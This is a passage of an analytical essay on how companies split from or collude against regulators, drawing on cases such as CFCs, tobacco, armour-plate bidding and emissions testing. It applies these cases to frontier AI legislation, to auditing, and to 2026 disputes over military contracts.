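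The threat of American regulation gave DuPont a strong reason to want a treaty, though officials didn't negotiate the company's defection. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance behind the treaty a coalition of "the green and the greedy", but the companies in it gained less than they expected. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, including the most widely used one, which still did some damage to the ozone layer. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new DuPont product.

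The producers divided again over substitutes for CFCs. DuPont and two European companies expanded production of substitutes that still harmed ozone while developing safer ones, whereas Britain's ICI moved more quickly to the safer ones. Falkner argues that these choices shaped their governments' positions. By the early 1990s, European governments other than France were pressing for an early end to some of the harmful substitutes, although the United States had led the campaign against CFCs.

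### Liggett's confession

Officials worked harder to divide the American tobacco industry. Several states had sued the cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Liggett, one of the smallest of the major companies, was running out of money and feared that losing a single state's case would bankrupt it. In 1996 its owner, Bennett LeBow, secretly negotiated a settlement with five states and a group of private plaintiffs, according to PBS. Liggett promised the states up to 7.5 per cent of its pretax profits for as long as 25 years, plus a few million dollars.

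A wider deal with 22 states in March 1997 cost Liggett more. The New York Times (1997) reported that the company agreed to pay a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years and to acknowledge that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. Liggett also admitted that the industry had aimed some of its marketing at minors, and promised to hand over documents and let its employees testify freely. The states planned to use the documents against the other manufacturers, according to Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997).

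In return, Liggett got terms that the states would not offer to any other defendant, partly because its help was so important to the remaining lawsuits, according to Law Insider's *Settlement Agreement*. Spier and Che describe defendants using the same method against plaintiffs. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reports that Philip Morris, the market leader, had recognised the danger and had been paying part of Liggett's legal fees. LeBow evidently valued protection from ruinous judgments more than that money.

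The other manufacturers began negotiating within weeks. In June 1997 they agreed to a national settlement that would have accepted federal regulation of tobacco, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in 1998. That November the four largest companies settled with 46 states instead. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. Liggett joined the settlement and owed nothing on sales up to roughly its existing market share.

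The 1998 settlement was much tougher than anything the companies had accepted before Liggett broke ranks, but it regulated them less strictly than the deal that had failed in Congress. It also gave the states and the companies a common interest in cigarette sales, because the payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold. The states passed laws that raised costs for small manufacturers who had not joined the settlement. Federal regulation came only in 2009, after Philip Morris had broken with its large rivals to support it. Those rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the leading brand.

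### California's deal with four carmakers

In July 2019 Honda again split from the rest of the industry, this time alongside Ford, Volkswagen and BMW. The Trump administration planned to freeze federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and to take away California's power to set its own. The four companies agreed with California to cut emissions from new cars by 3.7 per cent a year through the 2026 model year. This was weaker than the Obama administration's rule but much stronger than a freeze. The companies gained a predictable standard they could use in every state, whatever the courts decided about California's powers.

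California's officials had split the industry by negotiating with companies willing to settle, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler later backed the federal government in court. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the four companies that settled had illegally agreed with one another, but closed it early in 2020 without bringing a case. General Motors changed sides after the 2020 election, and the Biden administration adopted stricter federal limits in 2021.

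The inquiry shows how a government can use competition law against companies that unite around a stricter rule. Other carmakers had jointly supported the administration without attracting the same attention. Companies may lawfully lobby together, and the department had grounds to ask whether an agreement on emissions went beyond lobbying. But the timing would have worried any company thinking of joining the four.

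### Rating agencies

In all four cases, a company broke with its industry over what the rule should be or what the industry should admit. Companies that certify others compete differently, because the customers who pay them usually want a lenient answer.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the 1990s two of them, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the American market, and many officials thought that a strong third agency would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate debt in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings* (2011). After a merger in 1997, Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry grew from less than a tenth to about a third in 2007. Its share grew at different speeds in different industries, so the researchers could compare the two older agencies' ratings where competition from Fitch was stronger and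 where it was weaker.

Where competition was greater, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond prices less closely and were worse at predicting default. Agencies divide borrowers into investment grade and a riskier speculative grade. In one test using only Standard & Poor's ratings, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

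Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which counts against the possibility that defaults there were harder to predict anyway. They also got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual growth with a forecast based on its 1995 position. They favor the explanation that an agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later. Competition reduces those profits, so pleasing today's customer becomes more attractive, especially when years may pass before anyone can tell that a rating was wrong.

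The companies that issue bonds have paid for their own ratings since the early 1970s. Before that, investors paid, but cheap photocopying made it easy to share a rating without buying it. Becker and Milbourn warn against applying their result to every market. They cite research which found that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and their mistakes come to light sooner than those of rating agencies. Another study found that ratings of insurers improved when a second agency entered that market.

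### Garages that test exhausts

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied a market in which it was illegal for firms to be lenient. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Failing a car makes its owner 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and a loyal customer brings repair work worth far more than the test.

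The data covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles and controlled for the age, mileage, make and model of every car. Each extra competitor raised the chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred failing cars. Pass rates rose with each competitor up to about the sixth, and the first had roughly three times the average effect.

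Garages that utilities and city governments ran for their own vehicles had no customers to lose, and competition had no such effect on them. It had a much stronger effect on new garages, most of which were struggling to survive. These differences make it less likely that the effect arose because nearby garages taught each other tricks or had healthier cars to test.

The design of the test also mattered. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before testing it, but this also resets indicators that take many miles of driving to set again. The state accepted two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates among the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, whose results were harder to fake.

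A stricter limit doesn't solve this problem if garages can still cheat. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state tightened its emission limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Garages could hardly have made real repairs to that many cars so quickly.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, officials instead randomly assigned auditors to 233 of 473 factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development projects. Independent agencies rechecked some of the results, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

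Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the new auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer factories that were breaking the limit. The factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the way officials paid the auditors from the effects of the rechecks or bonuses.

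These cases suggest that rivalry raises standards when the companies neither choose nor pay whoever checks their compliance. Honda could profit from a cleaner engine because the EPA, not the customer, decided which cars met the limit. DuPont's reversal in 1988 followed measurements of the atmosphere by scientists who mostly worked for other institutions. The rating agencies and garages, by contrast, depended on the people they were judging, who could go to a competitor instead.

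Tobacco fits this pattern less well, because nobody was measuring the companies against a standard when Liggett settled. Courts and sworn testimony served a similar purpose, because the states could check Liggett's statements against its documents. Independent testing is also not enough if companies can fool the test. Volkswagen, one of the four carmakers that joined California in 2019, had earlier installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions only when it detected official test conditions.

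### AI companies and AI laws

Frontier AI companies have divided over legislation much as Falkner would expect. The company that already publishes detailed safety policies has been more willing to support rules that require them. The companies' first big fight was over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required the makers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it.

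Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed new agency and limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of its requests, and Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The split in the industry therefore gave Wiener an ally, but he had to weaken the bill, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

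His next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits.

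The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final version, from 2026, is much closer to California's law, with a maximum fine of $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it while asking for a federal law.

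The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act.

| Text | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who checks the companies | Result |
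|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Cautious support after changes | Auditors hired by each company, and the state's lawyers | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Asked for changes | Supported | The state, mainly from the companies' own reports | Law |
| RAISE Act, final version | Supported | Supported | A new state office, mainly from the companies' own reports | Law |
| EU code | Signed | Signed | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and EU officials | In use |

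The strictest American text divided the two companies most sharply and failed, while the New York law, which both backed, was milder. Hochul's changes had made that law easier to support, so the weaker text may have caused the agreement rather than the other way around. Division also doesn't explain the difference between Europe and the United States, since most companies accepted the stricter European code. They had less to gain by refusing, because they would still have had to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

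The companies and their supporters also fund opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. A legislator attacked by one side can now hope for help from the other, which makes proposing strict rules less risky. But Public First Action is the smaller fund and may not be able to match Leading the Future, and candidates who need Public First Action's money have a reason to prefer rules that Anthropic likes.

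Under SB 1047, auditors would have been hired by the companies they audited, so they would have faced some of the pressures that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. A developer unhappy with one auditor could have hired another the next year, and an auditing firm known for finding fault might have lost work. The bill's standards for auditors and its requirement that they be independent might have helped. The same problem could affect the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to bring inside their offices, as long as each company chooses its own.

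California's and New York's laws rely mainly on what the companies report. If a state punishes a company for breaking its own published framework, the company has reason to promise little. A careful developer that publishes demanding commitments takes on more legal risk than one that publishes vague ones. Customers or recruits may reward the careful developer enough to make up for that risk, as Amodei assumes when he describes a "race to the top", but the law does not.

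The EU's AI Act comes closer to the conditions under which Honda competed. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company hasn't supplied enough information or when officials need to investigate a serious risk. That power also covers Meta's models, although Meta refused to sign the code.

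## When suppliers to governments colluded: armour plate, gunpowder and shared contracts

When companies stop competing, officials have no ally inside the industry and cannot compare one firm with another. Suppliers to governments have colluded in this way several times. In the longest American case, the Navy tried for almost thirty years to make steel companies bid against each other for armour plate, until Congress paid for a government factory.

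### The Navy's second armour maker

In the 1880s the United States began building a modern navy. The law required American armour, which no American company could yet make. In June 1887 the Bethlehem Iron Company, later Bethlehem Steel, agreed to supply about 6,700 tons at an average of $538.76 a ton, according to Navy Secretary Herbert's *Letter from the Secretary of the Navy* (1895). Bethlehem first had to build a plant, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million, and it delivered nothing until August 1891.

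By 1890 Navy Secretary Benjamin Tracy wanted another armour maker besides Bethlehem. Carnegie's steel company at first declined because it did not expect armour to be profitable, but changed its mind after Tracy and President Harrison pressed it, according to *Armor Plate for the Navy*, the steel industry's own 1899 history. Tracy asked for a lower price than Bethlehem's, but Andrew Carnegie refused to sign unless he got the same price and about the same quantity, according to Tracy's later testimony, reprinted in *Senator's Argument for Government Armor Plant* (1916). Tracy was in a hurry and had nobody else to ask, so Carnegie's company started at Bethlehem's price.

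Tracy said he had seen no sign of collusion when he made the contract. But in 1893 the two companies signed further contracts one day apart at similar prices. The next year a House committee found that Carnegie's employees had falsified records, plugged holes in the steel and secretly re-treated plates that inspectors had chosen for testing. The company replied that its armour met the specifications anyway. If the Navy had dropped Carnegie, Bethlehem would have been its only armour supplier.

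### Cheap armour for Russia

In the mid-1890s Bethlehem sold Russia about 1,300 tons of armour at $249 a ton, roughly half what the US Navy was paying. Many in Congress took this as proof that the Navy was being overcharged.

The Navy's ordnance chief suggested a more innocent explanation, that a company short of orders might accept a loss to avoid closing its works and losing its skilled workers. Herbert also reported, with some doubt about the figures, that the English maker Vickers charged at least $413 a ton at home and bid $312 abroad. In a 1916 pamphlet, the Bethlehem Steel Company called the Russian armour a sample and said it sold Russia another 1,137 tons a few months later at $524 a ton.

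The price of $249 a ton was far less than the Navy paid, but it would have covered Bethlehem's running costs, since the Navy estimated labour and materials at about $196 a ton. It may not have covered the cost of the plant as well. Even so, makers on both sides of the Atlantic were cutting prices for foreign customers and not for their own governments, which suggests that they competed only where they had no settled share of the orders.

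In December 1894 Henry Clay Frick, who ran Carnegie's steel business, reproved Carnegie for giving away information that had let Bethlehem win the Russian order, according to the archive record *Frick writes to reprove Carnegie*. The letter suggests that the two American companies, sometimes allies abroad, were rivals for that contract, but also that information passed easily between them.

### Congress sets the price

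Herbert negotiated with both companies, and "after some altercation" they promised in writing to cut their prices by at least $50 a ton. In 1896 Congress told him to find out what armour cost to make. The companies refused to open their books, arguing that a customer had no right to examine a seller's costs in order to dispute its prices.

Herbert took the $196 a ton for labour and materials, added $50 for maintaining the plant and 50 percent for profit, and reached about $400 with the nickel. The industry replied that he had assumed too much output. It said a $3 million plant needed $300,000 a year for upkeep, which came to $150 a ton because each company made only about 2,000 tons a year, and left a profit of $34. If one company had made all 4,000 tons in one plant, the same upkeep would have cost $75 a ton. The Navy was therefore paying a good deal to keep two makers, even if neither was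 overcharging it.

In March 1897 Congress limited the price to $300. Bethlehem and Carnegie both declined to bid. The Illinois Steel Company offered to make armour at $300, but only if Congress promised it all the government's armour orders for twenty years. Congress then told the Navy to draw up plans for a government factory. In 1898 it raised the limit to $400 instead, and the companies accepted. The Navy had paid an average of $578, including nickel, for the previous two battleships, so Congress had cut the price by almost a third, much more than years of having two suppliers had achieved.

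The same pattern returned with a better type of armour, made by a process developed at the Krupp works in Germany. In November 1898 the Navy asked each company separately by letter for its price, and after interviewing their presidents it asked each for the lowest sum it would accept. Both said $545, in replies dated one day apart, and both said they would rather make the older armour at $400, according to Navy Secretary Long in *The Armor Question* (1899). The Navy could attribute about $78 of the $145 difference to materials and royalties. The companies said the rest covered a slower, riskier process.

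Long also reported that the Krupp licence barred American licensees from agreeing to tests more severe than those in Europe. Bethlehem and Carnegie therefore could not have competed on quality by offering to pass harder tests.

The Navy next tried to attract new companies with a large order. In March 1899 it advertised in ten cities for more than 24,000 tons of armour, worth about $8.4 million under the legal price limits. It received one bid, above the limit, from a scrap dealer who had no factory.

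### Midvale's low bid

A third company, Midvale Steel, finally provided the competition that Tracy had hoped to get from Carnegie. In 1906 Carnegie and Bethlehem submitted identical bids for the armour of two battleships, down to the date of first delivery, and asked $420 a ton for the main type. Midvale bid $346. The Navy gave Midvale half the work and the other two a quarter each at Midvale's price, according to *Armor Plate Contract*.

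This was a good bargain for the Navy, but it gave Midvale little reason to undercut its rivals again. If each ton cost $200 to make, leaving aside the cost of the plant, Midvale earned $146 a ton on half the order, or $73 for every ton in the whole order. If it had also asked $420 and received an equal third of the order, it would have earned $220 a ton on that third, which again comes to about $73 for every ton in the whole order. Its rivals would have earned twice as much as they did. Midvale could have done better by bidding just under $420, if it had been sure what they would bid. But a company that expects many more orders has to consider how its rivals will respond.

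In August 1913 the Salt Lake Herald-Republican's *Armor Bids Identical; Explanation is Sought!* (1913) reported that the bids matched once more.

| Date | Price per ton | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | $539 | Bethlehem alone, plain steel |
| 1890 | Same terms | Carnegie enters |
| About 1896 | $578 | Two makers, hardened nickel steel |
| 1898 | $400 | Limit set by Congress, similar armour |
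| 1899 | $545 asked | Both makers, Krupp armour |
| 1906 | $346 | Midvale bids against the other two |
| Early 1916 | $425 | Three makers, before Bethlehem's offer |

The armour improved over these years, so the prices aren't strictly comparable, but the two clear price drops came from a law and a new supplier.

### The government's own plant

Josephus Daniels, who became Navy Secretary in 1913, soon decided that only the threat of a government plant would bring reasonable bids, according to the local history *Origins*. In February 1916 the Senate's naval committee reported "every evidence of combination and collusion instead of competition, but no proof".

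Bethlehem fought the plan with advertisements in 3,257 newspapers. It argued that the Navy itself had prevented competition by asking all three companies for bids each year and then dividing the work among them whatever they charged. The Navy did this to keep spare capacity for a war. The three plants could make about 30,000 tons a year, and the Navy had usually bought about 10,000.

Daniels thought a government plant running at full capacity could make armour for $262.79 a ton. Bethlehem answered that this figure left out overheads, interest, insurance and depreciation, and that its own full cost would be about $399 a ton with its plant running at two-thirds of capacity. In March 1916, after the Senate had passed the bill, Bethlehem offered to cut its price from $425 to $395 for five years, or to accept any price the Federal Trade Commission considered fair.

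Congress could have accepted the offer and regulated armour makers like local gas companies, without spending $11 million on a plant. Bethlehem's opponents reasonably called the offer a "death-bed repentance", because the industry had refused to open its books twenty years earlier and now seemed willing mainly because it was about to lose its customer. The House rejected a proposal to let the commission set the price, and Congress approved the plant on 29 August 1916.

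The Navy's armour plant at South Charleston, West Virginia, failed as a factory. According to Salisbury (2006), in *Rendered Obsolete*, work on it began only in October 1918. It first poured steel in February 1921, and the Navy stopped construction a year later, around the time of the Washington treaty that limited battleships. The plant stood idle until 1939, when the Navy brought in Carnegie-Illinois Steel to run it. Carnegie-Illinois was a successor to the company the Navy had once recruited to compete with Bethlehem.

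Camp (2002), in *Birch rod to arsenal*, finds that the plant failed in its intended purpose but served others. It pioneered using a public producer as a yardstick for private prices, which the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, later did for electricity. Officials also used the idle plant as a threat to make private companies adopt fair labour standards. The plant's effect on armour prices is harder to establish. Bethlehem cut its price by $30 just as Congress was acting, but the Navy was also about to buy more than twice as much armour a year, so Bethlehem's costs would have fallen anyway.

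### How a split can raise prices without an agreement

The Senate committee may have found no proof of collusion because the companies had made no agreement. In two papers from 1989 and 1992, the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao showed how companies bidding for a contract that the buyer may split between them can end up charging high prices without talking to each other.

In an invented example, companies A and B each bid one price for a whole order and another for half of it. The buyer takes whichever is cheapest: A's whole bid, B's whole bid, or the two half bids together. The whole order would cost either company 100 to make, but half would cost only 45, because making the whole order requires paying overtime. If the buyer refused to split the order, the companies would undercut each other until the price reached 100.

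Now suppose that the buyer allows a split and prefers one if the prices are equal. B asks 110 for the whole order and 55 for half. A has these choices:

| What A does | What the buyer does | A's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the same as B | Splits the order, paying 110 | 10 |
| Asks 50 for half | Splits the order, paying 105 | 5 |
| Asks 60 for half | Takes a whole bid at 110 | 10 at most |
| Asks 109 for the whole | Gives A everything | 9 |

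Neither A nor B can do better than copy the other. The buyer pays 110 for something that costs 90 to make. It could have paid 100 by refusing to split the order.

The high price is stable because A's half bid doesn't compete with B's. The buyer needs both halves, so if A cuts its price, the buyer saves money and B still gets its share. Each company can also veto the split by asking an absurd price for its half, so a split happens only if it pays both of them at least as well as trying to win everything. Lower prices would be stable too, but 110 is the stable price that is best for the two companies. Anton and Yao's 1992 paper, in which neither company knows the other's costs, found that the split price doesn't vary with those costs. The buyer can therefore learn very little from the bids about what the product costs to make.

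Pratt & Whitney tried something like this veto in the 1984 engine contest by pricing its warranty to make splitting the contract unattractive. The attempt failed partly because GE did the opposite.

The result depends on half an order being cheap to make. If half an order cost 55, two halves would cost 110 and A would always rather undercut B for the whole order, so the bidding would end with one supplier. A buyer who still wants two suppliers has to promise to split the order whatever the bids are, as Bethlehem said the Navy did. Then neither company can win the whole order, and both can ask as much as the buyer will pay. The Air Force avoided this by deciding the shares only after it saw the bids and by keeping the option of giving one company everything. Anton and Yao also explored cases in which a buyer gains from allowing splits despite the higher price.

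### A powder maker kept whole

Senator Benjamin Tillman, the chief advocate of the armour plant, argued that the government had already protected itself from a "powder trust" and its excessive prices by making some of its own gunpowder. Du Pont led the trust, and in 1897 American and European powder makers agreed to divide up the world's markets. A company that received an inquiry from a foreign government had to find out what that government's usual suppliers were charging and could not offer less, so a navy that looked abroad for a second supplier would have received a rigged bid.

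The Justice Department sued Du Pont in 1907 and won. The 1912 decree created two new companies, Hercules and Atlas, to compete with Du Pont in dynamite and black blasting powder. But Du Pont kept all of its business in smokeless powder, the propellant for military guns, after Army and Navy officers argued that one large maker with its own research staff would serve them better than several small ones.

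The officers had grounds for this. Smokeless powder was difficult to make well, bad powder could blow up a ship, and the government's own factories gave them some idea of what it should cost. But the decree left the country dependent on Du Pont when it entered the First World War. Politicians objected to giving one company so large a contract, and Du Pont gave up its plans for a plant in West Virginia. The government took over the project in January 1918, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting. Workers built the town of Nitro in eleven months, but its plant had been partly running for only a week when the war ended. Meanwhile, Du Pont had built another plant for the government near Nashville, which was making powder by July. The officers were right that Du Pont was the better manufacturer, but nobody else was ready to replace it, as the politicians had said.

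### An agreement not to compete on pollution

Companies can also collude by agreeing not to improve a product. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control devices. According to the suit, they shared patents without charge, agreed to announce discoveries only together, and agreed on dates before which none of them would install the equipment.

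California's experience supported the accusation. The state's law required controls on new cars once officials had approved at least two devices. The carmakers said they could not have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by independent companies, and the carmakers then found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting guilt. They promised not to restrain competition in pollution controls, to license their existing patents free to anyone, and to limit their exchanges of confidential information. The settlement also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Such statements would have hidden any disagreement among the carmakers.

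Sharing patents could have helped every company clean up its cars sooner, and the carmakers defended their programme as cooperation on a public problem. Their promises about timing are much harder to defend, because they protected each company from a rival that might finish early. Among AI companies, an agreement to share a safety technique resembles the patent sharing, while an agreement that nobody will adopt a costly safeguard before a certain date resembles the promises about timing, even if the companies describe both as cooperation on safety.

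### Rewarding the first to confess

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler. The three carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had assured each other that none would clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

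Leniency programmes let the first cartel member to confess escape the fine. Suppose A and B run a secret cartel that will earn each of them another 40. If both stay silent, investigators have a one-in-five chance of discovering it and fining each company 100, so each company's expected gain is 20. If one confesses first, the cartel ends and the other pays 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first.

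| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 20, 20 | −100, 0 |
| A confesses | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

Without leniency, a company that confessed would pay 100, so neither would confess. With leniency, A stays silent only if it thinks the chance that B will stay silent is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If opening an investigation raises the chance of discovery from 20 to 60 per cent, the 20 in the top left becomes −20, and confessing is better for A whatever B does. Investigators can therefore start a race to confess long before they could prove a case.

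The United States began its leniency programme in 1978 but attracted about one applicant a year until 1993, when the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation and extended it to employees who cooperated. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) studied all the department's cartel cases over twenty years. Because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, he looked at how the number of discoveries changed. Discoveries jumped at first and then fell below their old level, which is consistent with leniency exposing existing cartels and discouraging new ones.

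Miller estimated from this pattern that leniency made the authorities 62 per cent more likely to detect a cartel and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59 per cent. The estimates depend on his model of how companies make decisions, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s may explain part of the effect.

Leniency would have helped the Senate committee of 1916, which suspected collusion but had no witness. But it works less well against cartels of government suppliers than against other cartels. Immunity from prosecution doesn't stop an agency from refusing to deal with a company that has admitted rigging its bids, and for a plant with only one customer, losing that customer could be worse than a fine. Leniency also doesn't help against the kind of bidding Anton and Yao describe, because companies that never made an agreement have nothing to confess.

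### Is frontier AI like armour plate?

Collusion is easiest when there are few sellers, one buyer, frequent and visible bids, and high costs of entry. The armour trade met almost all of these conditions.

Collusion is harder to sustain among more sellers because each has more to gain by cheating. Suppose that n companies share the profits equally, a cheater takes all the profit once, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Sharing lasts only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. The Navy had three armour suppliers in 1906, and the Pentagon has perhaps three frontier providers that could replace one another. The AI companies are less separate than the steel companies were. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Open-weight models add competitors at the lower end, though they can't do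 every job.

Frequent contests make it easier for AI companies to keep sharing government contracts. If a payoff a year away is worth 90 per cent of one today, three companies can keep sharing when the contract comes up every three years, because a payoff at the next contest is then worth 73 per cent of one today. With four years between contests it is worth 66 per cent, and sharing breaks down. If a government holds a new contest every few months to keep up with better models, a company that cheats gains for only a few months before its rivals respond. Larger and rarer contracts would make cheating more tempting, though no company able to fill the Navy's enormous order of 1899 cheated to win it.

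Collusion also requires companies to see who has cheated. AI providers publish their ordinary prices, so rivals would notice a cut within hours. Terms negotiated with a government are harder to see, and rivals may never read the clauses on use limits or classified work. Providers could therefore police a shared price more easily than a shared refusal. They also have trouble dividing the market because the products keep changing, and a company that expects to have the best model next month has little reason to accept a fixed share.

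The strongest reason to doubt that AI companies will rig prices against a government, as the armour makers may have done, is that AI companies also have other customers. An armour plant was useless for anything else, so the Navy could compare its prices only with those that foreign governments paid, and in 1895 it could confirm few of them. A ministry buying an AI model can see what banks pay for something very similar. This protection disappears for products that only a military buys, such as a classified version or a model trained for targeting.

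Building a new frontier model costs far more than building an armour mill did, but a company that already has a model can start selling to the military without building another. It mainly needs the government's approval to handle secrets. During the dispute with Anthropic, officials promised one start-up this approval much sooner than usual. Approving every company faster would make it easier for a newcomer to undercut the others, and would cost much less than Tracy paid when he gave Carnegie the same price as Bethlehem to get a second armour mill built.

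## AI companies and their employees acting together in 2026, and the antitrust limits

Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that helped the armour makers match each other's prices. But in 2026 some AI companies and their employees tried to act together on matters other than price. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse the military uses that Anthropic had refused, and from July, executives at several companies argued for slowing AI development together. Both attempts bear on whether a government can count on AI providers to stay divided, and on how far competition law keeps them divided.

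### The employees' letter

By the evening of 26 February, a day before Hegseth's deadline, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They believed the Pentagon was pressing both companies to accept what Anthropic had refused by using each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing people without human oversight.

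The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They checked that the signers worked at the two companies but let them stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half the signers giving their names. By 10 March there were nearly 900. The signers were a small share of each workforce, as Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI somewhat under 10,000. They may have mattered more than their number suggests if many were researchers whom the companies would struggle to replace, but this is hard to tell because so many were anonymous.

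Some went further in March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, filed a brief supporting Anthropic within hours of its lawsuits against the government, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. The signers, who included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. They all signed in a personal capacity, and their employers stood to win the work that Anthropic was losing.

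By then OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The two chief executives soon criticized each other in public. Amodei called Altman's statements about the deal "straight up lies", and Altman said it was bad for society when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the agreement, saying that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation. Google accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording in May.

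### Who has to coordinate

The employees could tell each other where they stood, but their chief executives decided what to sign. Suppose A's chief executive thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will hold out. He expects B's staff to publish a protest letter with 90 per cent probability if B's leaders plan to hold out, and 60 per cent if they plan to accept, since staff may object either way. If the letter appears, he should raise his estimate to about 69 per cent, which is still below the 83 per cent A needed in the stag hunt at the start. A public refusal by B's own chief executive would be much stronger evidence.

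Knowing each other's positions might not have been enough to make both companies hold out. The signers assume that each company would hold out if it were sure the other would, as in the stag hunt. But by 27 February everyone knew that Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI signed anyway. That is easier to explain if OpenAI gained more by signing while Anthropic was shut out than by refusing alongside it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI would answer that it never gave in, because its contract keeps similar limits. If so, the employees and the executives disagreed about what counted as holding out, and sharing information would not have settled that.

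Staff can also change what a company gains by accepting a deal when its rival refuses. In the opening example, a company that accepts alone gets 100, compared with 60 if both hold out, so resignations, lost recruits and angry customers would have to reduce its payoff by more than 40 to make refusing the better choice. The letter and a senior resignation evidently hurt OpenAI less than that. They may still have had some effect, since OpenAI tightened the terms of its deal within days of a public backlash.

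When Google left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018, other companies took over the work. The 2026 signers tried to prevent this from happening again by addressing both Google and OpenAI. They didn't address xAI, so the Pentagon would still have had Grok if both companies had refused.

Employees have a legal advantage over their employers because American law exempts much of what workers do together from antitrust law. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a policy statement on how it interprets that exemption. The exemption may not cover a protest about a customer's conduct, but employees who sign a letter are not fixing anyone's terms of sale. If their chief executives had agreed with each other to do what the letter asked, they could have been fixing terms of sale.

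### From a July statement to public endorsements

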